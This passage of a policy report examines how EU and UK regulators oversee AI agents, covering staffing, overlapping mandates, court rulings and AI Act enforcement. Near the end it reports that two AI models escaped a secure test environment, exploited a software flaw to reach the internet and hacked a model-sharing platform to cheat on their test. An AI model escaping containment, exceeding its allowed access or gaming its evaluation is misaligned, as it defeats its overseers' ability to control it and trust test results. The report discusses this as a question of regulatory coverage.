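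| Employer | Technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The DPC budgets about €66,000 in pay per employee, averaged across all roles. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that the ICO's staff costs had risen because of a larger workforce and "market rates for technical expertise", in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office*. The British institute is a public body and pays much more than the AI Office does, although still less than the companies. The AI Office also has to follow the Commission's slow hiring rules and balance its recruitment across member states.

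### Borrowed experts and shared tools

Several authorities have set up their own technical teams. The CMA created a data and technology unit in 2018, and the FTC opened an Office of Technology in 2023. Sharing experts makes more sense for a small authority, which may not have enough AI cases to keep such a team busy.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) runs a Support Pool of Experts, a list of outside specialists whom national authorities can bring in for a project. The list had 635 names by late 2025, of whom 453 had legal expertise, 160 had technical expertise and 21 had both. An authority that wants technical help to test an agent therefore has less than a third of the list to choose from. The list expired in February 2026, and the EDPB has begun recruiting for a new one that will run until 2030.

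The pool had started 30 projects by the end of 2025 and finished 25. Only nine authorities had proposed any. One project produced a guide to privacy risks in large language models, which includes a worked example of an AI assistant for travel and scheduling. Another improved a free tool for auditing websites so that authorities can share their results. Both are useful, but the Board has described no 2025 project that examined a particular company's agent. The language model guide took seven months, which is acceptable for general advice but slow for an investigator whose evidence may disappear.

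The Board also trains authorities' own staff. In October 2025, about 50 experts from 24 authorities spent two days in Brussels learning from one another about AI and how to audit it. Two days is too short to teach a lawyer to test software, but the meeting can help officials in small countries learn whom to ask for help.

France has gone further by employing its shared specialists permanently. PEReN, a government digital expertise unit under three ministries, carries out technical work for regulators. It had designed a study of generative AI for the telecoms regulator, Arcep, and the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, adapted the method for its shopping test. The Autorité now wants PEReN and similar services to pay particular attention to agents and run experiments on them.

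A unit that answers to ministers is less suitable for some data protection cases, because the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be fully independent and they sometimes investigate government departments. In those cases, an authority could still borrow PEReN's tools and run the tests itself.

PEReN also contributes to INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, whose tasks include analysing agentic systems. Such institutes have skills that most regulators lack. But the UK institute has no power to compel companies and tests their models largely by agreement. If it passed everything it found to the ICO or the CMA, companies might show it less. To avoid this, it could teach regulators how to test agents but not share what it learned about a particular company.

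Regulators can also use AI for some of the work. The French authority used it to write the test questions, and the CMA has tried an AI tool that searches procurement data for signs of rigged bids. An AI system could also go through millions of log entries and pick out the purchases where an agent chose the more expensive shop, leaving staff to check a sample. But if an authority investigating OpenAI sent the company's confidential records to a model that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI could learn what the investigators were looking for. The authority could avoid this by running a model on its own computers.

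### Is money the main limit?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective oversight of agents needs deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. The Irish figures support this, since the DPC's workload grew much faster than its budget. The GDPR obliges data protection authorities to handle the extra complaints, whereas the CMA and the FTC have much more freedom to choose their cases. If the DPC received another €5 million, it might spend most of it on ordinary complaints before anyone tested an agent.

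The ICO's accounts suggest that a regulator can be short of staff even when it has money. The ICO finished the year to March 2026 with a surplus of £5.5 million and returned £0.9 million of government grant. Staff costs were £0.7 million under budget. In its February accounts, the ICO (2026) explained that it had started the year with a relatively high vacancy rate. Low pay may have contributed to the vacancies, but the accounts don't show which jobs were empty.

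Higher spending doesn't guarantee better results. Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit* reported that the ICO's performance fell significantly while its staff costs were higher than ever. Complaints were also rising, so performance might have been worse without the extra spending.

Legal access matters most when the cause of a problem is hidden. With twice the budget, the French authority could have asked ChatGPT and Gemini more questions, but it would still have needed the companies' records to see what instructions or commercial terms shaped the answers.

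Access to an agent is also of limited use if a regulator's staff lack the expertise to examine it. DPC staff saw the back end of ChatGPT Agent before its European launch, but outsiders can't tell whether those staff had the skills to spot a flaw in it.

Regulators' priorities are probably the main limit on their testing of publicly available agents. They already have the legal right to run such tests, and the French experiment provides a method and code that they could copy. They could repeat each question, record the recommended prices and publish the results every few months. Finding out why an agent prefers one shop is harder, because it takes both specialists and the provider's records. A few specialists shared between authorities would help more than a general budget increase spent mostly on handling complaints.

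Authorities could also preserve evidence earlier by asking the provider to keep an agent's logs, its instructions and the version of the model it used as soon as a serious complaint arrives. The request would take little effort. If an authority waits until it has found a specialist, the provider may have deleted the logs and replaced the model.

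## What happens when one agent falls under several regulators?

One AI agent can fall under four British regulators at once, and none of them has authority over the others. They coordinate through a forum that can't decide cases. EU law goes further. Since 2023, it has required a competition authority that relies on data protection law to consult the data protection authority. But the EU's regulators still lack a clear legal basis for sharing confidential evidence with each other.

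### One offer, four regulators

In March 2026, the DRCF used a large UK retailer's customer assistant to illustrate the overlap. The assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and returns, applies loyalty discounts and starts refunds. It can read purchase histories and place orders within a spending limit. It also connects to other agents that adjust prices and order stock.

Suppose Gareth asks this assistant for a washing machine that has sold out. The assistant looks at his past purchases, checks other shops' websites, and offers him a more expensive machine with a loyalty discount and store credit to cover the difference. Each regulator would have its own questions about that offer.

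| Regulator | Questions about the offer |
|---|---|
| ICO (data protection) | Did software alone decide whether Gareth got the credit and the discount? Did the retailer explain how it uses his data? |
| Financial Conduct Authority, FCA | Does the retailer need authorisation to offer this credit? Could it foreseeably harm him? |
| Ofcom (communications) | Does checking other shops' websites make the assistant a search service? |
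| CMA (consumer) | Did the assistant hide important terms or steer him away from a better offer? |
| CMA (competition) | Did the pricing agents collude with rivals or exchange sensitive information with them? |

A retailer would probably not expect Ofcom to ask whether its assistant is a search engine. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a service that searches more than one website or database may count as one. Its provider must then assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, such as fraud, or content that is harmful to children. The DRCF says whether a service counts depends on the facts. The definition doesn't fit the DRCF's own example well, because the assistant in it doesn't offer general search or comparison across other shops' sites.

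The regulators' expectations can also be in tension. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, so the retailer may want to record which customers are ill or in debt and check how the assistant treats them. The ICO would ask why the retailer holds such sensitive information. The retailer could probably satisfy both regulators by keeping the information in a separate record that the assistant can't read, but it would have to work out that design from two sets of rules.

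The example doesn't establish which regulator would lead if the offer went wrong. Without a clear lead, regulators may duplicate each other's work, make conflicting demands, leave some issues uncovered, or reach different conclusions in different countries.

### Duplicate investigations

Four authorities opened formal investigations into Grok's sexualised images within about five weeks in early 2026. Ofcom began on 12 January, the European Commission on 26 January, the ICO on 3 February and Ireland's DPC two weeks later. Grok's image tool wasn't an agent, but an agent that caused similar harm would face scrutiny from the same authorities.

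Ofcom and the Commission were investigating how X had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content, while the ICO and the DPC were investigating the use of people's personal data. The investigations overlapped mostly in the facts they required, since all four regulators needed to know how the feature worked, what filters it had and what the company knew before releasing it.

Some duplication is useful. If the DPC takes three years over its inquiry, people in Ireland may still benefit from changes that the Commission obtains sooner. Duplication becomes wasteful when four teams with few technical specialists each reconstruct the same system from scratch.

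### Conflicting demands

The best-documented conflict between opening data to rivals and protecting it concerns Google's search data, which include what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked. Under Article 6(11) of the DMA, Google must share these data with competing search engines on fair terms, after anonymising searchers' personal data. On 16 July 2026, the Commission issued a binding order on how Google must do this. AI chatbots with search functions are also eligible to receive the data, and Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

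The conflict is hard to avoid because rare searches are both the most useful and the most revealing. A small search engine can already interpret a common search like "weather". Data on unusual searches would improve it more, but may also identify the people who made them.

Google's existing offer favoured privacy. It included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. According to PPC Land, the Commission's full decision shows that this rule and a second threshold for results together removed at least 90% of distinct searches and 30–40% of total search volume. Only one company had signed up, and it had acquired only a small sample.

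The Commission chose a different method, which compares the details attached to a search instead of requiring identical text. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* sets out how the safeguards changed between the April draft and the July order:

| Safeguard | April draft | July order |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in users who must share the same language, location and device details | 50 | 1,000 |
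| Exact time of each search | Shared | Removed |
| Searches by one person that can stay linked | No fixed limit | Three |
| Isolated system for the recipient's processing | Not required | Required |

The time of a search matters because anyone with another timestamped record of the same person's activity could match the two. The order also requires testing an AI model before release to check that it doesn't reproduce the shared data. Wolters Kluwer considers these measures a real improvement but notes that a search made up entirely of common words can pass the filters even if only one person has ever typed that combination.

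A company subject to two mandates can use one as an argument against the other. Google had argued that the draft endangered users, telling a Politico newsletter that its security team had linked searches to named people in less than two hours. It also had a commercial reason to object. PPC Land reports that Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. Google's argument may still be right, and the Commission did raise the threshold twentyfold.

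The order may not have ended the conflict. In a May letter to the Commission, EDPB chair Talus (2026) described the Board's comments as targeted and not as a general endorsement. National data protection authorities also keep their powers over both Google and the companies that receive the data. A chatbot provider could therefore receive data as the order allows and still face a GDPR case. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports a lawyer's further objection that the Board departed from its own guidance by accepting contracts as part of the anonymisation.

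EU legislation doesn't say which demand prevails. The DMA and the AI Act both apply "without prejudice" to the GDPR, so they don't override it as later and more specific laws normally would. Wünschelbaum points out in *Without Prejudice to What?* that these clauses don't explain how two laws can govern the same processing. He thinks authorities should balance the aims of both laws within the GDPR's own open-ended tests, such as whether a company's interest is legitimate. This is sensible, but a company can't know the result in advance.

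### Gaps that each regulator leaves to another

The Grok case also exposed a gap in regulators' powers. Ofcom could investigate X because people share content there, but it said in February 2026 that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, and some chatbots do neither. The ICO's investigation included the company behind Grok, but the ICO deals with personal data, so it could do nothing about an illegal image of an invented person. The government said in February 2026 that it would change the law.

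Gaps in enforcement can also arise where two regulators both have power to act. Suppose the retailer's assistant works out from Gareth's purchase history that he rarely compares prices, and charges him £12 more than other customers. The ICO might see a vague privacy notice, a common and rarely urgent fault. The CMA might see a price that the shop displayed accurately and Gareth accepted. Each could reasonably give the case low priority and assume that the other was better suited to handle it. If the assistant did this to 100,000 customers, they would lose £1.2 million in total.

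This second kind of gap is harder to detect, because no statute needs changing and no regulator has refused to act. A shared register of complaints would help. If the ICO and the CMA each received 40 complaints about the same assistant, too few for either to act on, the register would show both regulators all 80, which might be enough.

### Different answers in different countries

Until June 2026, whether rival AI assistants could use WhatsApp depended on the country, because Italy's competition authority had acted against Meta's ban on them months before the European Commission did.

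That difference ended because the Commission could act for the whole area. No authority can act for both the UK and the EU. For example, the rules for an assistant that refuses people credit without human involvement are stricter in Madrid than in London. The retailer can run two versions of its assistant or apply the stricter rules everywhere. Two versions cost more to test, and a regulator that examines one learns less about the other.

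Differences between countries do have some value as experiments. Italy's order gave the Commission an example of an authority that had already intervened.

### The Meta ruling

The main EU judgment on overlapping mandates arose from a February 2019 order by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. The authority objected that people could use Facebook only if they let Meta combine their Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites. It reasoned that Meta was abusing a dominant position by imposing terms that broke the GDPR. Meta challenged the order, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority could find a breach of the GDPR.

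The Court of Justice ruled on 4 July 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. Access to personal data had become important to competition between digital companies, so the court thought it would be unrealistic to exclude data protection law from the analysis. But the competition authority doesn't take over enforcing the GDPR, and it has to work with the data protection authorities.

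That duty comes from the principle of "sincere cooperation" in the EU treaties, which requires public authorities to help one another apply EU law. The court turned it into a procedure:

| Situation | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
| A data protection authority or the Court of Justice has ruled on the same or similar conduct | Follow that ruling on the GDPR, but draw its own conclusions under competition law |
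| The scope of the ruling is unclear, or a data protection authority is investigating | Consult that authority and, if necessary, wait for its decision |
| Nobody is investigating, but the conduct seems to break the GDPR | Consult the data protection authority |
| The data protection authority doesn't object or reply within a reasonable time | Continue with its own case |

The rule in the last row prevents a slow regulator from blocking another indefinitely, although the court didn't define a reasonable time. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted two German data protection authorities and the Irish DPC, and none had objected.

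Norway's data protection authority cited the ruling ten days later in its temporary ban on Meta's personalised advertising. In Germany, Meta gave users more control over combining their data and withdrew its appeal in October 2024, more than five and a half years after the order.

The same reasoning could apply to an agent provider. If a dominant company made people accept training on their emails as a condition of using its assistant, a competition authority could treat that as an abuse. The authority would have to consult the DPC first if the company had its headquarters in Dublin. The DPC's December statement on private messages would help show its view, but it isn't a formal decision that the authority must follow.

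The judgment concerned only competition authorities, but the duty of sincere cooperation is general, so courts would probably apply similar reasoning to a consumer authority. The judgment doesn't bind British regulators, whose duties come from particular statutes. For example, the CMA must consult the ICO, the FCA or Ofcom before using its digital markets powers in a way likely to seriously hinder their work.

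### Can two regulators fine the same conduct?

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence, and the Court of Justice applies it to heavy administrative fines. The test is whether both cases concern the same facts, even if the two authorities enforce different laws. X could be fined separately for training Grok on public posts and for letting it edit photographs to undress people, because the facts are different.

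The rule has an exception, which the Court of Justice explained in its 2022 judgment in *bpost*. Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, but a court annulled the fine. The competition authority also fined bpost €37.4 million over the same discounts. The Court of Justice held that a second case can be lawful if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules make it foreseeable that both authorities may act. The authorities must also coordinate, act close together in time, and keep the total penalty in proportion to the seriousness of the conduct.

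In theory, a GDPR fine of 4% of worldwide turnover and a competition fine of 10% could add up to 14%. The second authority to act would have to take the first fine into account. It would also need to show that the two authorities had coordinated, so a regulator can lose its case through poor cooperation.

Article 50 of the EU Charter protects against repeated punishment, but it doesn't block every order. Even after one authority had fined the retailer, a data protection authority could tell it to delete Gareth's data, and a consumer authority could tell it to change the offer. Conflicting orders may cause more trouble for an agent than a second fine, and Article 50 doesn't prevent them. The Charter no longer applies in Britain, where a company would have to rely mainly on general legal principles such as proportionality.

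### A duty to consult without a clear right to share

A regulator can consult another without sharing its case file, but the consultation is then less useful. In July 2026, the EDPB called on the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, including confidential information, for enforcement (EDPB, 2026). Talus based the request on direct experience of working with other digital regulators. *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the Board's warning that complex complaints, including those driven by AI, make the problem more urgent.

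This matters for agents because companies often show their inner workings to only one authority, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent and the DPC. If a competition authority later wanted to know whether that agent favoured certain shops, it might have to ask OpenAI for the same information again.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote to the Commission again on 12 November about the missing legal basis. On 2 December it published its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*, after a twelve-week consultation with regulators in other fields. A template can save two authorities months of drafting and settle whom to contact and when, but it can't authorise them to share evidence if the law doesn't allow it.

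Britain has more established ways for regulators to work together. The CMA may pass information to another authority for certain purposes, although the Enterprise Act 2002 makes unauthorised disclosure a criminal offence. The ICO and the CMA also have a memorandum of understanding, which isn't legally binding.

### What can the coordinating bodies decide?

None of the coordinating bodies can decide a case about an agent.

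| Body | Members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| DRCF | The CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom | Research, joint advice and informal alignment |
| Ireland's Digital Regulators Group | The DPC and the consumer and competition, communications and media regulators | Discussion and informal alignment |
| High-level group under the DMA | European bodies and networks for data protection, competition, consumer protection, telecoms and media | Advice to the Commission |

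The DRCF's members keep their separate powers, budgets and priorities. If the ICO and the CMA disagreed about the retailer's assistant, the DRCF could bring their officials together but couldn't choose between them. One advantage is that each regulator remains accountable for its own decisions. The Irish group works similarly, but its discussions can matter across Europe because the DPC is often the lead authority.

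Joint guidelines have more practical force because the authorities that write them also enforce the laws, or coordinate those that do. A company that follows them has a strong argument that it acted reasonably, though a court can still disagree. The Commission and the EDPB have three sets under way:

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DMA and GDPR | Draft from October 2025, with no sign yet of a final version |
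| AI Act and GDPR | No sign yet of a published draft |
| Competition law and GDPR | Work began in spring 2026 |

Both bodies have to adopt the final text on the DMA, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*. In March, the European Commission (2026) expected adoption in the last quarter of the year. The Commission nevertheless relied on the draft for its binding Google order in July.

The guidelines on the AI Act would help agent companies most, because the Act and the GDPR both cover matters such as risk assessment and transparency. In June, IAPP (2026), the association of privacy professionals, wrote that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. That timetable now looks very optimistic, because the Board took a year to finalize its draft guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

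The work on competition law is at an earlier stage, as The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules* (2026) reported in April. Seven years after the Bundeskartellamt's order, EDPB (2026) asked companies basic questions for an event in October: where data protection and competition law conflict, and whether data protection had ever affected the remedies in a competition case.

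In its finished guidance on platforms, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that a recommender system's choice of content may count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if it has serious consequences for someone. This helps platforms that let an agent select job advertisements for people, because they now know that both laws may apply to the same ranking.

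Businesses and their associations sent 18 of the 33 responses to the consultation on those guidelines. According to EDPB (2026), they concentrated on how to apply the rules on automated decisions, advertising and age checks in practice. The public authorities that replied were the respondents most concerned about conflicting enforcement and practical cooperation with data protection authorities.

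In a pilot that began in 2024, Britain's DRCF offered more direct help by letting companies with a new product put one question to all four regulators and receive a joint informal answer. The retailer could have used such a service to ask about Gareth's offer before launching the assistant. The answer wouldn't have stopped any regulator from investigating later, but the retailer would have learned about Ofcom's question.

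### Has coordination changed an outcome?

The Google order offers the best evidence from the EU of a specific change following talks between two authorities. The Commission discussed anonymisation with the EDPB on 6 February, 18 March and 30 March 2026, before publishing its draft on 16 April. Talus wrote in May that the Commission had updated some technical measures after early exchanges, further reducing the risk that someone could identify users.

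The larger changes between April and July are harder to attribute. The Commission had the Board's written comments by then, and met the Board again on 15 June. It also had more than 140 consultation responses, an outside testing report and Google's claim to have broken the anonymisation. Wolters Kluwer sees the stronger safeguards as a response to concerns from commentators and stakeholders generally. The Board probably contributed, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much.

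In Britain, the CMA worked with the ICO on Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Removing them was expected to improve privacy but could have strengthened Google's own advertising business. In February 2022, the CMA accepted Google's legally binding commitments to take both privacy and competition into account. Google later abandoned the plan, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025. It is therefore unclear how well the compromise would have worked.

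In both examples, two regulators worked on one identified company, and one of them could issue or accept something binding. The DRCF has published useful joint analysis of agents, but there is no public example yet of its discussions changing what a company's agent does.

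## Would a new AI agency oversee agents better?

A new AI agency would probably do better than existing regulators at testing the most capable models and investigating incidents involving several companies. It would add little for someone like Gareth, whose shopping agent overpaid for a washing machine, because consumer authorities already enforce a law that covers his problem. Most governments that have acted have combined old and new bodies. The EU has gone furthest, so it offers the most evidence for both sides.

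### The case for a new agency

Few people know how to test an AI agent, and dividing them among many regulators leaves each with almost none. If the EU had 100 such specialists and shared them equally among its 27 member states, each country would get fewer than four, or about one each for its data protection, consumer and competition authorities. A single agency could put all 100 in one team and give them the computers they need.

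A new agency could also look at the whole system. Several companies each hold part of the record of what Gareth's agent did, and each existing regulator asks only about matters within its own mandate. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report under the AI Act. This would help most when agents from different companies interact.

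Existing authorities mostly act once a product is on sale. Ireland's DPC holds talks with companies before they launch, but these are voluntary. A new agency could have the legal power to require tests before launch, as medicines regulators do. It could also give companies one place to ask questions, whereas the retailer that offered Gareth store credit had four regulators to think about.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. In Britain, Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. Both proposals cover how companies build powerful models, so consumer authorities would still have to deal with refund agents and hidden commissions.

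### The case for existing regulators

Existing regulators can open cases now, while a new agency would first need a law, a budget and staff. When Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp, the European Commission used ordinary competition law against it without waiting for a statute on AI.

Existing regulators also have case law, which is hard to replace. Lawyers can use the Google Shopping and Trivago judgments to predict roughly how a court would treat an agent that favours its owner's shop. A new agency enforcing a new statute would have no such judgments, and companies would dispute the statute's basic terms. Such disputes can take a long time to settle. The GDPR had applied for nearly eight years before WhatsApp won the right to challenge the EDPB directly.

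Another argument against a new agency is that it could be captured, meaning that it would gradually come to serve the industry it oversees. An agency that dealt only with a few AI companies would depend on them for information and probably for many of its recruits. The CMA also deals with hotels, supermarkets and many other businesses, so any one industry has less influence over it. Gardhouse and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. They report complaints that several American developers had privileged access late in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models, though these complaints were about writing rules, not enforcing them. General regulators face similar accusations, as the long dispute over Ireland's DPC shows.

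The British government preferred existing regulators to a new agency in its 2023 white paper, and so did the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, in September 2026. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who spoke at the same 2023 hearing as Altman, also preferred to build on existing US regulators.

France's Autorité de la concurrence found that most of those it consulted about AI agents wanted a stable legal framework. They said that many laws already apply, including competition law, the AI Act and the DMA, and that new rules take too long to write for such a fast-changing field.

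But only about 40 organisations and individuals contributed, and companies that sell agents have an obvious reason to prefer no new rules. Someone who wants stable rules need not oppose a new agency, since a government could keep every rule and change only who enforces it. Agents raise questions of competition, consumer protection, privacy, financial stability and cybersecurity. The Autorité called for closer coordination for this reason, and advocates of a single agency start from the same observation.

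### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act sets up one central body, the AI Office within the European Commission, and leaves most other enforcement to national authorities. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. National "market surveillance authorities" check finished AI systems once they are on the market. The term comes from EU product safety law, under which similar authorities check goods such as toys and machinery.

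An agent is usually a finished system with a general-purpose model inside it, so both levels can be responsible. A 2026 EU amendment clarified this by giving the AI Office exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company, or another in its group, also developed the model, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the Office covers AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include products under EU safety law, some high-risk uses, and AI in policing, border control, finance and the courts.

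| Agent | Who oversees it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own agent, running on OpenAI's model | The AI Office |
| A start-up's agent, running on a model rented from OpenAI | A national authority for the agent, and the AI Office for the model |
| A German bank's agent that assesses loan applications | Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, for the agent |

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts this division with the GDPR's one-stop-shop. The division has a clear advantage, because a dispute about OpenAI's model goes straight to the Commission without waiting for a draft decision from the Irish regulator. But Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that enforcement of the Act remains mostly national and could be uneven. The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, can advise and coordinate but can't decide cases.

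The AI Office also hasn't brought oversight under one regulator. The GDPR, consumer law and competition law still apply to all three agents in the table, so the Office is one more authority for OpenAI to deal with. Even within the Commission, a separate team from the AI Office enforces the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who sees the main remaining gap as institutional and recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

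### Old bodies, new bodies and a missed deadline

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The list slightly understated progress because it omitted Denmark and Finland, which already had laws in force. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, had a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had named both kinds of authority that the Act requires, one to supervise the market and one to approve the bodies that certify products. Another 12 had made some progress, and six had named neither.

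Most countries chose bodies they already had.

| Arrangement | Examples |
|---|---|
| One existing body supervises the market | Cyprus and Lithuania (communications regulators), Italy (cybersecurity agency) |
| Many existing bodies share the work | Ireland (15 bodies), Finland, the Netherlands (ten, in draft legislation) |
| An existing body coordinates, and sector regulators keep their sectors | Germany, France (in draft legislation) |
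| A new AI body | Spain (AESIA), Poland (in draft legislation) |

All nine countries that were ready by June had used existing bodies or ministries, but most of the late countries were planning to use existing bodies too, so this is only limited evidence that existing regulators are quicker. Germany gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated energy, telecoms and post. Its new powers took effect only on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Governments lost most of this time agreeing and passing laws, which they would need for a new agency as well as an existing one.

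The Spanish agency, AESIA, is the best test of a new national body. Spain created it in 2023, and the digital minister, Óscar López, has said that Spain was the first country in Europe with a state agency for overseeing AI, according to La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish government's website. Three years later, the law dividing up supervision was still a bill. ECIJA's *The Government approves the draft Organic Act on the responsible use* says AESIA would supervise high-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, along with the Act's transparency duties. The data protection authorities, the central bank and the securities regulator would keep sectoral roles. When it presented the bill, the government called AESIA a "referee" and stressed that it was not creating a new network of authorities.

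AESIA would therefore have little role in overseeing Ana's assistant, which turned away a prospective tenant in Madrid. The AI Act doesn't list choosing private tenants as a high-risk use, although assessing their creditworthiness can be one. The AEPD would remain the more important regulator, because the man's complaint concerns his personal data and an automated refusal.

Countries that rely on existing regulators still need a body to coordinate them. Ireland's 15 authorities include the Data Protection Commission and the consumer and competition authority, and Euronews (2025) reported that a National AI Office would eventually coordinate them centrally. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur has a coordination centre, which can receive a complaint and pass it to the right authority. But the centre cannot instruct the other authorities, as the internet industry association eco (2026) complained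 when parliament passed the AI law. Opposition parties and campaigners also warned of muddled responsibilities, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*.

The delays have done less damage than they might have, because the EU also postponed the duties that national authorities will spend most of their time enforcing. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records its final approval on 29 June. The new dates are:

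- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The original date was August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. The original date was August 2027.

Late standards were a major reason for the postponement. The standards are meant to set out in detail how companies can comply, and as of mid-2026 the standards bodies did not expect to finish them until the last quarter of the year.

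However, the Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation have applied since February 2025. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. In a country that hasn't named one, nobody can receive the complaint. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against such a country, but those are also slow.

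### Can the AI Office act before release?

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Fines can reach 4% of turnover under the GDPR and 10% under competition law, so a company may face larger fines from data protection and competition regulators.

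A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on their test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of its kind.

The breach is also a good test of the argument that a new body could act before release. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) wrote in August that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. But according to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found it unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The two accounts are compatible. Developers have to notify the AI Office while they are still training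 a very powerful model, so the Office can learn of it early, but that doesn't clearly make the Office responsible for every experiment in a company's own laboratory, where this incident began.

A new agency would have the same problem if its founding law had the same exemption. An existing regulator could at least demand the records if legislators gave it clear authority over internal testing. A regulator's powers before release therefore depend more on the wording of the law than on whether the regulator is new.

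The Office has used its new powers fairly quickly. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September, covering safety, security and copyright. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. No existing authority in Europe appears to have asked so many developers such a broad set of questions about agents at once. The Commission doesn't appear to have imposed a fine under these powers yet.

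Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast developments and that enforcement was not at the level he would like. The AI Office has to follow the Commission's procedures, so it does not necessarily act quickly just because it is new.

### Rules that rely on the companies

Gardhouse and colleagues offer the most detailed criticism of how the AI Act enforces rules on agents. They examine how authorities monitor agents, how much the Act relies on industry, and how well the EU funds enforcement.

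**Monitoring** relies mostly on companies' reports before a product reaches the market. The developer of a very powerful model notifies the AI Office during training, submits a safety framework, and supplies a report on the model by its release. But an agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions people give it later. If Ana's company connected her assistant to a tenant-checking service a month after buying the assistant, the report on the underlying model would not cover that service. The service's provider may also fall outside the Act's main categories, because it supplies neither a model nor an AI system.

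Human oversight has a similar problem. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it, and can tell customers which measures to take. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that customers have no clear duty to take them, even though they are closest to what the agent does.

Companies have a large role in deciding what the rules mean. The standards committee's members come largely from companies, because academics and campaign groups often lack the money or time to take part. Its standards include methods for measuring accuracy, for example, but no minimum level. Companies also decide whether their own systems are high-risk. The code of practice lets developers choose safeguards they consider "appropriate", as long as they justify the choice. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

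The criticism about funding bears most directly on a new agency. The AI Office is the closest thing in Europe to the specialised body that reformers want, yet it struggles to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that legislators need to expand regulators' expertise and capacity, not only refine the rules. That would help the AEPD or the CMA as much as it would help a new agency.

This legal analysis was written before the Commission had used its powers over models, so it isn't evidence of how the AI Office performs in practice. In an open letter described in the November newsletter, The Future Society and two other groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them. The letter supports part of Gardhouse and Oueslati's argument, but it isn't independent support because both are associates of The Future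 Society.

Reliance on companies' own reports is a fair criticism all the same, though it applies equally to the Irish DPC's talks with companies.

### American and British plans

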